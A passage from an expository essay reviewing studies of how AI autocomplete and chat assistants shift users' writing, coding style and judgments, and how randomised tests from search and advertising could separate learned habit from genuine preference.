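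### Leanings that people bring with them

So far the suggestions have done most of the moving, but people also resist them in revealing ways. Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, had 414 people write seven short stories each on their phones. Most participants saw up to three suggested next words, as on an ordinary phone keyboard. For each story, chance decided whether the suggestions matched a common stereotype, such as a male president, or went against it. The table shows how many male characters people wrote for every female one:

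| Character | No suggestions | Suggestions of a man | Suggestions of a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |

Suggestions that pointed towards a woman had a large effect on what people wrote. Suggestions that pointed towards a man had no effect distinguishable from chance, presumably because most people were going to write about a man anyway. Even when every suggestion pointed towards a woman, people still wrote about men more often. In the detective story, people were clearly less likely to accept a word that would make the partner a woman than one that would make the partner a man.

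An acceptance rate usually depends on both what people want and what the assistant happens to offer. This experiment randomized the suggestions, so the gap between the two rates gives a fair idea of people's own preferences. A coding assistant could similarly suggest a loop half the time and a comprehension the other half, wherever both would work. If Ruth accepted 80% of the comprehensions and 30% of the loops, that would be much better evidence of her preference than any number of accepted comprehensions alone. However, the test would measure her preference in month six and could not show how she acquired it.

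### Suggestions in the writer's own style

An assistant can also adapt its suggestions to the writer. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) asked 176 people to write an email alone, then a project proposal and a cover letter with suggestions, in varying order. A randomly chosen half first submitted a writing sample. GPT-4o reduced each sample to five features, such as tone and sentence structure, which the assistant tried to match. Suggestions appeared only on request and were at most one sentence long.

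The writers rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each text felt like their own. Suggestions that matched a writer's style raised this rating by 0.43 points. They also raised the share of the final text that came from accepted suggestions by five percentage points, from roughly 30%. People who pressed Tab purely out of habit would have accepted as much text in any style, so at least some of these acceptances seem to reflect how people wrote before they saw any suggestions.

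Submitting a writing sample could also explain the result. Only the personalized group had to do this, and it may have led them to expect suggestions in their own voice and to feel more attached to the finished text. Even with matching, writers felt that the assisted texts were less their own than the email was. Without matching, they rated the two assisted tasks about a point lower than the email, though a proposal may feel less personal than an email whoever writes it.

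The age of the sample matters too. If Ruth submitted code from before she installed her assistant, matching it would bring the suggestions closer to what she preferred then. If she submitted code from her sixth month with the assistant, it might repeat habits it had taught her, and she would sincerely feel that the result was hers.

### Planting wrong suggestions

*To Tab or Not to Tab* tested how people respond to suggestions that nobody should accept, whereas matching a writer's style tests how they respond to suggestions they should like. In the study, 55 students in a Java course at Temple University had up to an hour to solve one programming problem with an assistant that suggested single lines of code. Occasionally it offered a planted line that conflicted with what the student was doing, such as `count--`, which lowers a counter, when the student needed `count++`, which raises it.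 The students didn't know about the planted lines.

People who accepted more suggestions with Tab also accepted a larger share of the planted ones (correlation 0.73). Part of this correlation arises because the planted lines count towards both figures, but it still suggests that many of the heaviest users of Tab were not filtering out the bad lines.

A more useful measure would compare how often each student accepted good and bad lines. Suppose two students each accept 80% of the ordinary suggestions, but one accepts 10% of the planted bad lines and the other accepts 75%. The first student evidently reads the suggestions and likes most of them, while the second hardly distinguishes good lines from bad. The 80% acceptance rate is therefore decent evidence of what the first student wants but very poor evidence of what the second wants.

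The second student may have acted out of habit, but also out of trust. A beginner may also read `count--` carefully and not see the problem, or a student may plan to test everything at the end. It is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right. Students who looked at suggestions for longer accepted somewhat fewer planted lines, but the correlation of −0.26 is weak enough to be chance in a group this small. Accepting planted lines also had little relation to whether the finished program passed its tests.

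The researchers could have separated trust from habit by telling a random half of the students, midway through, that some suggestions were wrong, and then watching who began to check. Even this would not show what anyone prefers. If Ruth accepts a faulty comprehension, she wasn't reading closely, but she may still prefer comprehensions to loops.

### Minutes instead of months

People can quickly stop reading suggestions in full. One of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed read each suggestion to the end until about the fourth sentence, then "kinda started believing in it" and pressed Tab before finishing. By that account, the writer stopped because of an expectation learned in a few minutes. Agarwal and colleagues saw acceptance rise from 9.2% in the first third of a task to 15.9% in the last third, in tasks that took about three minutes. That rise is larger than the one in Copilot's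 logs over six months. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the assistant had more text to work with by the end, which seems a far more likely explanation than a change in taste.

Nearly all of these experiments ended after one session. The students had a single lab class, and writing the posts about social media took about six minutes, including the survey. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions weeks before the writing task, but not weeks after it. A shift of half a point might disappear by the next morning, or it might grow with repeated sessions until people reached the end of the scale. The researchers also slanted their suggestions heavily in one direction, while Ruth's assistant only sometimes offers her a loop. Multiplying the effect of one session by six months of use would therefore give a meaningless number. These experiments also don't show what people do once the suggestions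 stop. Researchers can find that out only by taking the assistant away.

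## Experiments that take the assistant away

Suppose Ruth's company switches off her assistant at the end of month six, and the next day she needs a list of active users. If she types a loop, her earlier use of comprehensions depended on seeing the assistant's suggestions, whereas typing a comprehension would show that she has learned something that lasts without them.

Neither outcome is enough to tell what she preferred before she had the assistant. She might type the comprehension out of habit, because her taste has changed, because she now understands its advantages, or because she picked it up from her new team's style guide. If she types the loop, she may have liked loops all along and accepted comprehensions to save typing, or she may have come to prefer comprehensions but never learned to write one herself because the assistant always supplied the syntax.

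A randomly chosen group that never had the assistant takes care of the style guide, which affects both groups equally. Suppose programmers write comprehensions 70% of the time with the assistant on and 50% after the company switches it off, while the comparison group writes them 30% of the time. Then

effect with the assistant on = 70 − 30 = 40 points

effect that remains afterwards = 50 − 30 = 20 points

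Half of the effect disappeared when the suggestions were removed. The remaining 20 points combine habit, taste and learning. To separate these, researchers could show the programmers finished loops and comprehensions side by side. Someone who types comprehensions automatically but picks the loop when shown both probably has a habit. Showing those who pick the comprehension that its speed gain is negligible on their data would help separate learning from changed taste.

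Most of the experiments that remove an AI use simpler tasks than this, many of them with right answers.

### Errors that outlast the AI

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease from images of dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample with more dark cells than light was positive, and the rule was reversed for the rest. A simulated AI labelled each sample and was usually right, but it always mislabelled samples with 40% dark cells. People working without the AI classified nearly all of those samples correctly.

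In the second experiment, 199 people classified 60 samples with or without the AI, then 25 more on their own. In the third, 197 people classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, and chance decided which came first. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples with 40% dark cells:

| Experiment | With the AI | Afterwards, without it | Without ever having used it |
|---|---|---|---|
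| Second | 35% | 18% | 5% to 6% |
| Third | 37% | 33% | 7% |

By the calculation above, about 45% of the AI's effect remained in the second experiment and 87% in the third. The 87% figure is less certain, because the people who hadn't used the AI were classifying their first 40 samples, while the others were classifying their second 40. Results also varied widely within each group, so the averages probably combine some people who repeated almost every error with many who repeated none.

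Noticing the AI's mistakes did not prevent this. In the second experiment, 58% of the people with the AI said they had noticed errors in its recommendations. In the third, 81% of participants said so.

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may have been slow to start checking again after relying on the AI, or they may have learned a new rule from it. If they were only slow, their errors should have declined as they worked through the unaided samples, but in the third experiment the errors did not clearly decline. The researchers also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer and had never been labelled by the AI. People who had used the AI put these in the category that matched its error 58% of the time in the second experiment, compared with 43% for people who hadn't. In the third, the figures were 74% and 53%. These samples are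 the best analogy for Ruth's choice, because both versions of her code work.

The third experiment also tested whether working unaided first would protect people, and it did not. People who began alone misclassified 7% of the critical samples, then 37% once they had the AI, the same rate as those who had it from the start. The record of their unaided work did not predict what they did minutes later. Ruth has written loops for years, though, which is far more practice than 40 samples.

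In a follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the task in three experiments with 175, 198 and 243 people. Without a warning, the error rate in the first experiment fell from 29% with the AI to 19% after it was removed. In the second, it fell from 35% to 31% when the AI's mistakes were false alarms, and stayed at 24% when they were missed cases. The effect has therefore been replicated, at least by the same researchers, but its size varies a lot between versions of a simple task.

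Warnings that the AI could be wrong reduced the errors people made after it was gone. In the second experiment, people who had read a warning made errors on 13% to 14% of the critical samples, compared with 24% to 31% for those who hadn't. But the warning made no clear difference to how people sorted the ambiguous samples. They sorted them the AI's way 59% of the time with a warning and 66% without.

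This may help explain why warnings had no effect in the experiments on the death penalty and other political topics. A warning prompts people to check, which helps most when they have a right answer to check against. If so, a warning would do more to help Ruth catch a faulty comprehension than to keep her from coming to prefer correct ones.

### Answering before the AI does

Researchers can also look for learned effects without switching the AI off, by asking people to answer before they see its advice. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. After answering, each person saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI leaned towards "more sad". Because people gave their first answer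 to each set before seeing the AI's, any drift in first answers had to come from earlier rounds.

Exactly half of the sets were sadder than average. Before the AI was involved, people called 49.9% of all the sets more sad. Over the 300 rounds with the AI, 56.3% of their first answers were "more sad", rising from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. People also switched their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them. A log that recorded only final answers would mix this switching with the learned drift in first answers.

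Learning this way can also improve people's judgment. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After practice with an accurate algorithm, the average error in their first answers fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm shifted their estimates toward its bias. People said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but Glickman and Sharot measured equal influence from both. Ruth might likewise remember the useful things her assistant taught her and overlook the rest.

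A third experiment comes closer to testing preferences, because the question had no definite answer. Glickman and Sharot asked people which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. People then looked at pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which showed white men 85% of the time. People picked the white man in 32.4% of rounds before seeing the pictures and in 38.2% afterwards. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

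All of these measurements were taken within minutes of participants seeing the AI's output, and Glickman and Sharot note that nobody yet knows how long the effects last. In the task with faces, some participants may also have tried to guess the AI's answer so they wouldn't have to change their own. A final block without the AI would have helped distinguish this guessing from a real change in how they saw the faces.

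The method would suit a code editor. In a small random share of cases, Ruth's assistant could wait until she finished her loop and then offer to replace it with the comprehension, much as "next edit" suggestions already do. Her first version would show what she writes without a suggestion, and whether she accepted the replacement would show which version she prefers when she sees both. However, she would still know the assistant was there and might pause to wait for it.

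### Ideas a month later

The longest of the laboratory studies, *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), followed 61 students for 30 days. Each day for the first week, the students listed unusual uses for an everyday object and proposed new features for a product. Of the 61, 31 were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT from day two to day six. Everyone worked unaided on days one and seven, and again a month later, when they listed uses for a sponge.

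On day six, the students using ChatGPT had an average novelty score of 39.8, compared with 14.8 in the control group. On day seven, without ChatGPT, they scored 17.6 and the control group scored 13.0, a gap small enough to be chance. This suggests the quality of their ideas had mostly returned to what it would have been if they had never used ChatGPT.

Their ideas did not become as varied again. Liu and colleagues measured how close students' answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical:

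| Day | Control group | ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nobody has ChatGPT) | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 6 (one group has it) | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 7 (nobody has it) | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30 (nobody has it) | 0.33 | 0.39 |

About 40% of the day-six gap remained on day 30. If this is right, people can keep the kinds of ideas an assistant gave them after losing the boost in quality. A company that removed its assistant might then find that Ruth and her colleagues still wrote similar code, even if that code was no better than before they had it.

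The evidence is thin, though. The day-30 result comes from one task, and the reported p-value, below 0.001, probably overstates the certainty because each student's answers are used in many comparisons. Another measure, of how widely the ideas were spread, showed no narrowing on day seven. The paper's results on quality are also inconsistent. The text reports no significant difference on day 30, but one table shows that students who had used ChatGPT scored significantly higher on novelty (p = 0.038). Students may also have listed similar uses for a sponge only because they remembered the same examples, not because they liked them.

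Larger but much shorter experiments complicate these findings. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2025; preprint 2024), Kumar, Jordan and colleagues had 460 people list unusual uses for three objects. Some worked alone, some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, and some saw seven strategies for coming up with their own. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and listed uses for a final object without help.

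People who had seen strategies kept producing more similar ideas in the final round, and their ideas were less original than those of people who had never had help. People who had seen ready-made ideas showed no clear lasting effect, but they had often ignored the AI's list, and their ideas had not become more alike even while it was available. There was little effect to persist, so this result need not contradict the ChatGPT study, although it seems to. A withdrawal test can show that an influence has faded only if the influence was there in the first place.

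In a second experiment by Kumar and colleagues, 640 people looked for a word that links three others, as "book" links "shelf", "log" and "worm". People given guidance by the AI later scored 10.6 percentage points lower on their own than people given no help, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 18.6. People given answers did not differ clearly from either group. Each experiment took only 10 to 12 minutes, and the guided group may have scored lower because reading the longer guidance tired them.

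If strategies outlast ready-made ideas, comments and explanations might change Ruth's code for longer than the suggestions she accepts at a glance. This is a guess based on word games, but a company could test it by giving some programmers explanations and others only code.

### Losing an assistant is an event too

People who lose an assistant may behave differently from people who never had one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems. The researchers gave 191 of them an AI that would supply the answer on request, then removed it without warning before the last three problems. These people then did worse and gave up more readily. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers interpreted skipping a problem as a lack of motivation rather than ability.

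The same could happen with code. If Ruth writes a loop on the day she loses her assistant, she may be annoyed and choose whatever takes the least thought. Her choice a few weeks later would be better evidence of her taste, although she could have picked up new habits by then.

She may also have learned less from six months of suggestions than one would expect. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 school pupils practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice and 17% worse in a later exam without it.

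In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students did programming tasks, and 29 of the students used AI. The AI users scored higher, at 0.89 out of 1 compared with 0.69, but remembered less of their code immediately afterwards. 48% of them could accurately recall a line of it, compared with 85% of those who worked without AI.

People who can't recall their code are unlikely to have weighed the merits of its style, which makes one of the five explanations for Ruth's acceptances less likely. But they could still absorb a style without remembering any particular line. None of these experiments recorded which of two working versions people chose after the AI was taken away.

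### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

A government ban made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, used this as a natural experiment on 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. They compared the change in activity in Italy with the change in the other two countries, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it.

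During the ban, Italian developers' output fell by 6.4% relative to the others. Bonabi and colleagues measured output by counting new projects, saved changes to code and requests to merge changes. Developers' use of programming languages that were new to them fell by 8.4%. An earlier study by Kreitmeir and Raschky compared only the four days before the ban with its first four days, and found no overall effect on the amount or quality of work. Four days may be too short for changed working habits to show up in finished code.

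These results measure what developers did, not what they liked. Someone who stops trying a new language after losing access to ChatGPT may want to use that language just as much, but find it too hard to learn alone. The ban also left tools such as Copilot available, so many programmers still got suggestions as they typed. The study covered everyone on GitHub in these countries, including people who had never used ChatGPT, so the average is weak evidence about heavy users.

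An analyst could use the same public code to study taste, by counting comprehensions and loops in Italian developers' Python code before, during and after the ban and comparing them with French code from the same weeks. If comprehensions became rarer in Italy during the ban and recovered afterward, some developers had depended on ChatGPT to write them. If nothing changed, the developers may have a lasting taste or habit, or ChatGPT may never have affected their style.

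### People who won't work without AI

Developers had no choice about the ban, but researchers need volunteers, who are becoming harder to find. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. From August 2025, it paid 57 open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one.

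More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed, but it thinks the main reason was that developers now expected more from AI. In the terms used for Ruth, that is a learned expectation. A developer can refuse to work without an assistant and still have no preference for the style of code it writes.

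Refusal causes different problems depending on when it happens. If Ruth holds back a task before the random draw, the remaining tasks still give a fair comparison, but they don't represent her usual work. She might submit only simple filters, and the researchers would learn nothing about her taste in nested conditions. If she drops a task after learning that she must do it without AI, the two sets of tasks are no longer comparable. METR saw both problems, including one developer who finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

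METR's raw figures suggest that AI made newly recruited developers about 4% faster, with a plausible range from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR believes the true gain is probably larger, because AI was likely to have helped most with the developers and tasks missing from the study.

In a study of taste, it is harder to guess which way refusals will bias the result. Suppose 100 programmers have used an assistant for six months. Without it, 60 of them would write comprehensions 40% of the time, and the other 40, who relied on it more, would do so 80% of the time. The true average is 56%. If 30 of the heavy users refuse to work unaided, the average among the remaining 70 is about 46%, and the researchers would underestimate how much of the assistant's style the programmers had kept. But if the heavy users had never learned to write comprehensions themselves and would go back to loops, their refusal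 would lead the researchers to overestimate it.

Without making assumptions about the people who refused, the researchers can only give a range. The 70 who took part contribute 32 percentage points to the overall average, and the 30 who refused could add anything from 0 to 30, so the average lies between 32% and 62%. If programmers who never had an assistant write comprehensions 30% of the time, the lasting effect is between 2 and 32 points. That comparison group is also a problem, because people willing to go six months without AI may be unusually attached to their own way of writing code.

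METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks. These should work better for measuring taste than productivity, because writing twenty short functions takes an hour or so and few people would refuse to do that without the assistant. But an hour without it shows only the first reaction to losing it, and people turn down the longer break that would show a settled preference. A company that runs an assistant could instead hide a few suggestions at random while people do their ordinary work.

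## Randomised tests in live search and advertising systems

Search engines and advertising systems have long made small random changes during ordinary use. Their logs pose the same problem as Ruth's, because people click on a result or an ad partly out of interest and partly because of what they have learned to expect from earlier ones.

### Why people click the top result

Radlinski and Joachims, in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, studied people searching a large archive of academic articles. Users clicked the fifth result in only about 5% of searches, but they clicked the fiftieth result more often than that when the software moved it to first or second place. The fiftieth result was almost certainly less useful than the fifth, so users clicked it because of its position.

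People may click the top result because they never look further down, or because they trust the engine to put the best result first. An earlier laboratory study by Joachims and colleagues measured the combined effect. Volunteers searched with Google while the researchers sometimes swapped the top two results. In the 56 cases where experts later judged the lower of the two more relevant, volunteers clicked the upper one 19 times and the lower one 13 times.

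Good results further down the page lose clicks because users don't notice them, which researchers call position bias. Users also click poor results near the top because they trust the ranking, which is called trust bias. Trust is probably the bigger problem for code suggestions, since text that appears at the cursor is hard to overlook.

### Subtracting the clicks that trust adds

Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, use a model that covers both biases:

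P(click) = a × relevance + b

Relevance here means the probability that the user really wants the result, and *a* and *b* depend on its rank. Let *t* be the chance that a user looks at that rank, *p* the chance that they recognise a relevant result as relevant, and *n* the chance that they mistake an irrelevant one for relevant. Then

a = t × (p − n)

b = t × n

So *b* is how often people click results they don't want, and *a* + *b* is how often they click results they do want.

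Suppose that people click 90% of relevant results and 40% of irrelevant ones at the top rank (invented figures). Then *b*, the click rate for irrelevant results, is 0.4, and *a*, the difference between the two rates, is 0.5. If 65% of the people shown a certain result at that rank click it, its relevance is (0.65 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.5, which means that only half of them wanted it.

An analyst can apply the same correction to each showing separately. Each click counts as (1 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 1.2, and each showing without a click counts as −0.8. Over 100 showings, 65 clicks and 35 non-clicks add up to 50.

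Earlier methods only reweighted clicks, dividing them by a number that depended on the rank. This corrects for users overlooking lower results, but not for their trust in higher ones. Suppose people click 90% of relevant results and 40% of irrelevant ones at the first rank, but 60% and 10% at the second. Moving a result from second to first then multiplies its clicks by 1.5 if everybody wants it, 1.86 if half of them do, and 4 if nobody does. The analyst would therefore have to know how relevant a result is before choosing the right weight. Vardasbi and colleagues prove that no set of weights solves this, except in the unlikely case that trust inflates clicks on relevant and irrelevant results by the same factor.

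In tests with up to eight million simulated clicks on real search queries, the subtract-and-divide correction produced rankings close to the best possible. But the simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes.

A coding assistant usually shows one suggestion at a time, so it has no equivalent of rank. But *a* and *b* could depend on how long someone has used the assistant. Say Ruth wants half of the suggestions she sees. In week one she accepts 90% of those she wants and 10% of those she doesn't, so her acceptance rate is 50%. By month six she checks less and accepts 40% of those she doesn't want. Her acceptance rate rises to 65%, even though she still wants half of the suggestions and accepts 90% of those.

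To undo this, the company would need to know how often she accepts suggestions she doesn't want. It could plant errors, as the researchers did with the Java students, but that would only measure how often she accepts broken code. She might catch every broken line and still accept a working comprehension where she would prefer a loop. The correction also recovers only what she wants now. If six months of suggestions had given her a taste for comprehensions, the formula would count that taste as relevance.

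### Swapping neighbours at random

Radlinski and Joachims found a way to compare results without estimating trust. Their software, FairPairs, groups neighbouring results on a page into pairs, tossing a coin to decide whether to start from the first result or the second. It then tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two results, so no result moves by more than one place.

When someone clicks the lower result of a pair, the software counts a vote for that result over the one above it. It ignores clicks on the upper result because people mostly read down the page and often don't look at the result below the one they click. If results A and B are neighbours, each appears in the lower place half the time, so position puts both at the same disadvantage. A is more relevant if people click it beneath B more often than they click B beneath A.

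This method assumes that relevance is the only thing about the results that affects clicks, and that a result's own relevance affects its clicks more than its neighbour's relevance does. Radlinski and Joachims tested the method for about three months on the archive's search engine, using 44,399 searches by people who didn't know about the experiment. The software also sometimes moved the fiftieth result into the top eight, to create pairs in which one result was very likely worse. As the theory predicts, people clicked the lower result in a pair less often when it was the fiftieth result than when it came from the original top five. A poor upper result made people slightly less likely to click the one beneath it, perhaps because they gave up on the page, but this effect was much smaller.

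The closest equivalent for code is to offer Ruth a loop or a comprehension at random. Randomising works better in search because searchers trust a position on the page, and swapping two results gives each an equal share of that trust. Ruth may instead trust a style. If the assistant's comprehensions have been right for months and she has rarely seen its loops, she may check loops more carefully and reject more of them, even when the style is chosen at random.

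### When no correction works

The subtract-and-divide correction turns each click or non-click into a number and averages the numbers. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (Oosterhuis, 2022) proves that, if the analyst can't control how results appear, any method of this type can be right on average only if the click probability is a straight-line function of relevance.

In many plausible kinds of choice, the probability of a click doesn't rise linearly with relevance. Suppose a user considers all the items and picks one with a probability equal to its relevance divided by the total relevance of all the items. If the other items' relevances add up to 0.01, an item with relevance 0.1 gets 91% of the clicks and one with relevance 1 gets 99%. Clicks barely differ despite the tenfold difference in relevance, and no averaging method can recover the difference in relevance without bias.

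Ruth's choice may well have this form, since she compares a suggestion with the code she would otherwise have to type. When the code is tedious, she has little desire to write it herself, so she accepts nearly any suggestion, and her acceptance rate hardly depends on how much she likes it.

The other main approach is to fit a complete model of how people click, estimating relevance and attention together. Oosterhuis found no clear limit on the behaviour such models can handle, but they may leave the answer undetermined however much data there is. In his example, a search engine shows four results in two different orders:

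| Rank | First order | Clicks | Second order | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 90% | B | 80% |
| 2 | B | 64% | A | 72% |
| 3 | C | 40% | D | 20% |
| 4 | D | 5% | C | 10% |

If everyone looks at the top rank and the click probability is attention multiplied by relevance, then A's relevance must be 0.9 and B's 0.8, and 80% of people must look at the second rank. For C and D, we can infer only that C is twice as relevant as D. C's relevance could be 1 and D's 0.5, with 40% of people looking at the third rank and 10% at the fourth, or C's could be 0.5 and D's 0.25, with 80% and 20% looking. Both versions predict every click rate in the table, so even a billion more searches in the same two orders couldn't distinguish them. Showing either C or D in one of the top two places would determine the relevance of both.

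Models usually give a single estimate, even in cases like this. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) train a model to give a probability distribution for each result's relevance and for the attention each rank receives. In tests on 100,000 simulated searches, the best version's distributions for attention centred on the true values, while an ordinary model with single estimates underestimated attention to the top three ranks. The new model also predicted clicks better.

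The widths of its distributions are less reliable. In theory, training can shrink each distribution to a single point, however uncertain the true value is. Stopping early and rewarding the model for spreading probability over more values help to prevent this, so the researchers regard the widths as a useful approximation. The simulated users also had no trust bias. For Ruth's log, a model of this kind would ideally show that a strong taste with little trust and a weak taste with a lot of trust both fit. That would represent the uncertainty better than a single number, but only a change in what the assistant shows her could narrow the range.

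### How Google measured what ads had taught people

These search methods estimate what someone wants today, but Google's advertising researchers wanted to know how past ads had changed people. People may learn to ignore ads after seeing many useless ones, which the researchers call ads blindness, or learn to notice ads after seeing good ones, which they call sightedness.

Learned effects are hard to measure by showing one group the ordinary ads, A, and another group different ads, B, for several months. People click A and B at different rates even on the first day, and that immediate gap changes with the season and with other updates to the system. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that learned effects are often much smaller than these fluctuations, which they found "basically impossible" to remove by modelling.

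The researchers solved the problem with a post-period, in which both groups saw the same ads after months of seeing different ones. Any remaining difference in behaviour must have come from what the groups saw earlier, because they were now treated the same. Both groups also saw the same ads before the test, so the researchers could check that they behaved alike at the start.

A post-period produces no answer until the test ends. To follow learning as it happens, the researchers added what they call a cookie-cookie-day experiment. Google told users apart by cookies, small files that identify a browser. One group of cookies gets B every day. Each day the software also draws a fresh random group from a large pool that otherwise gets A, and shows it B for that day only. Then

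learned effect on a given day = clicks by the constant group − clicks by that day's fresh group

Both groups see B under the same conditions on the same day, so seasons and updates affect both equally, and the groups differ only in their history.

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads this way. In each case, people's willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off. Exponential curves with the same learning rate fitted all ten well. The studies usually lasted about three months.

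*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked drove the change. This also made a quirk of long-lived cookies a less likely explanation, since there is no obvious reason why such a quirk would track ad quality. The effects were strong on phones, and Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search by about 50% over two years, with good results for both users and revenue, although a short test would have favoured more ads.

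All of these measurements describe groups. They can't show whether a particular person skipped an ad because of earlier ones.

### Later refinements

*Novelty and Primacy* (2021) estimates learning from an ordinary A/B test, without needing a new group of users each day. It subtracts the control group's change since the first day from the treated group's change over the same period. This makes the test easier to run, but the estimate also counts as learning anything that alters the treatment's immediate effect partway through. If an update improved the comprehensions an assistant writes but not its loops, the results would suggest that users had learned to like comprehensions.

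People often join a test on different days, which allows many comparisons between experienced and new participants. In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026) combine all these comparisons, giving the most weight to the most precise. They tested the method by adding artificial effects to two weeks of real clicks from 41,768 users. Its margins of error were half as wide as those of the cookie-cookie-day method and about a third as wide as those of the 2021 method.

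They also account for people who leave. In one simulation, extra ads raised clicks at first and had almost no long-term effect on the people who stayed, but so many people quit that the company lost overall. Quitting would also distort a test of users' preferences, just as it can inflate the average acceptance rate in Copilot's logs.

Learning can take much longer than a typical test. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) assigned almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. Researchers also tried to estimate the same effects from Pandora's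 ordinary logs. Even with detailed controls and a separate constant for each listener, the estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign. Attempts to separate taste from habit in an assistant's logs without an experiment may have the same problem.

Short tests usually show the correct direction of a long-term effect. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the results after two weeks and after two months led to the same decision 95% of the time. The exceptions tend to involve the quality of content. After a month, Facebook users whose feeds had weaker filters against clickbait were more active than others, but after two years they were less active.

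### A test for a coding assistant

A company could adapt these designs to test whether suggestions change how people write code. It would randomly assign users to two groups. For eight weeks, wherever either a loop or a comprehension would work, the assistant would suggest a comprehension to one group and a loop to the other. For the next four weeks, both groups would get the same suggestions.

Google could show both groups the same ads, but giving both groups the same coding suggestions is harder because the assistant bases them on the surrounding code. After eight weeks, one group's files contain more comprehensions, so the same software would keep suggesting more of them to that group. In the final weeks, the assistant should therefore choose between the two styles at random, with equal probability, wherever both would work, regardless of what the file contains.

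During those weeks, the assistant would also hide a small random share of its suggestions, perhaps 2%. It would log each hidden suggestion along with what the user typed instead. Filters already hold back many suggestions, so users would hardly notice a few more missing. Researchers could also use the hidden suggestions to measure how long users take to write unaided, which Mozannar and colleagues couldn't get from their logs. This test should put off far fewer participants than switching the assistant off for weeks.

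The main outcome should be the share of suitable places where the finished code is a comprehension, whether the user accepted it or typed it. The acceptance rate would be misleading, because users change what they ask for. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an example with two models for writing emails. One is at least as good as the other on both routine and difficult requests, but its excellent first answers encourage people to make more difficult requests, so its overall success rate is lower, at 81% compared with 87%. To limit this problem, the software should use the code above the cursor to decide whether a place is suitable, before the user has typed anything there.

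Here are some invented results:

| Share of suitable places where users wrote a comprehension | Group offered comprehensions | Group offered loops | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the eight weeks | 36% | 30% | 6 points |
| Afterwards, same suggestions | 33% | 30% | 3 points |
| Afterwards, suggestion hidden | 32% | 30% | 2 points |

Of the six-point gap during the test, three points remain once everyone gets the same suggestions, and these are the learned part. The other three are the immediate effect of having a suggestion on the screen. Two of the three learned points appear even when the screen shows no suggestion, so neither trust in a suggestion nor an automatic press of Tab can explain them.

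The subtraction assumes that the parts add up. It would give the wrong answer if, for example, people who had learned to like comprehensions also responded more strongly to seeing one. A gap between the two groups also doesn't show whose preferences changed, since the second group might have learned to prefer loops. Comparing both with a third group that kept the ordinary mixture throughout would show this.

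The number of users needed is modest for a large company. Suppose each user reaches 50 suitable places in the last four weeks, and users' rates have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. With 900 users in each group, the margin of error on the three-point gap is about two points either way. Measuring the gap for hidden suggestions takes many more users, because only 2% of the 50 are hidden, or one per user. The margin on that gap would be about four points with 900 users and about 1.3 with 10,000.

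Eight weeks may be too short for the full effect to develop. Sigerson and colleagues report that when social media platforms change how they rank content, the effect on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If preferences for code changed at that speed, eight weeks would produce about three-quarters of the eventual change, and the three points would grow to four. Nobody has measured the speed for code, but the company could do so with a cookie-cookie-day comparison, by giving a fresh random set of ordinary users only comprehensions for one day.

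### What the test would leave open

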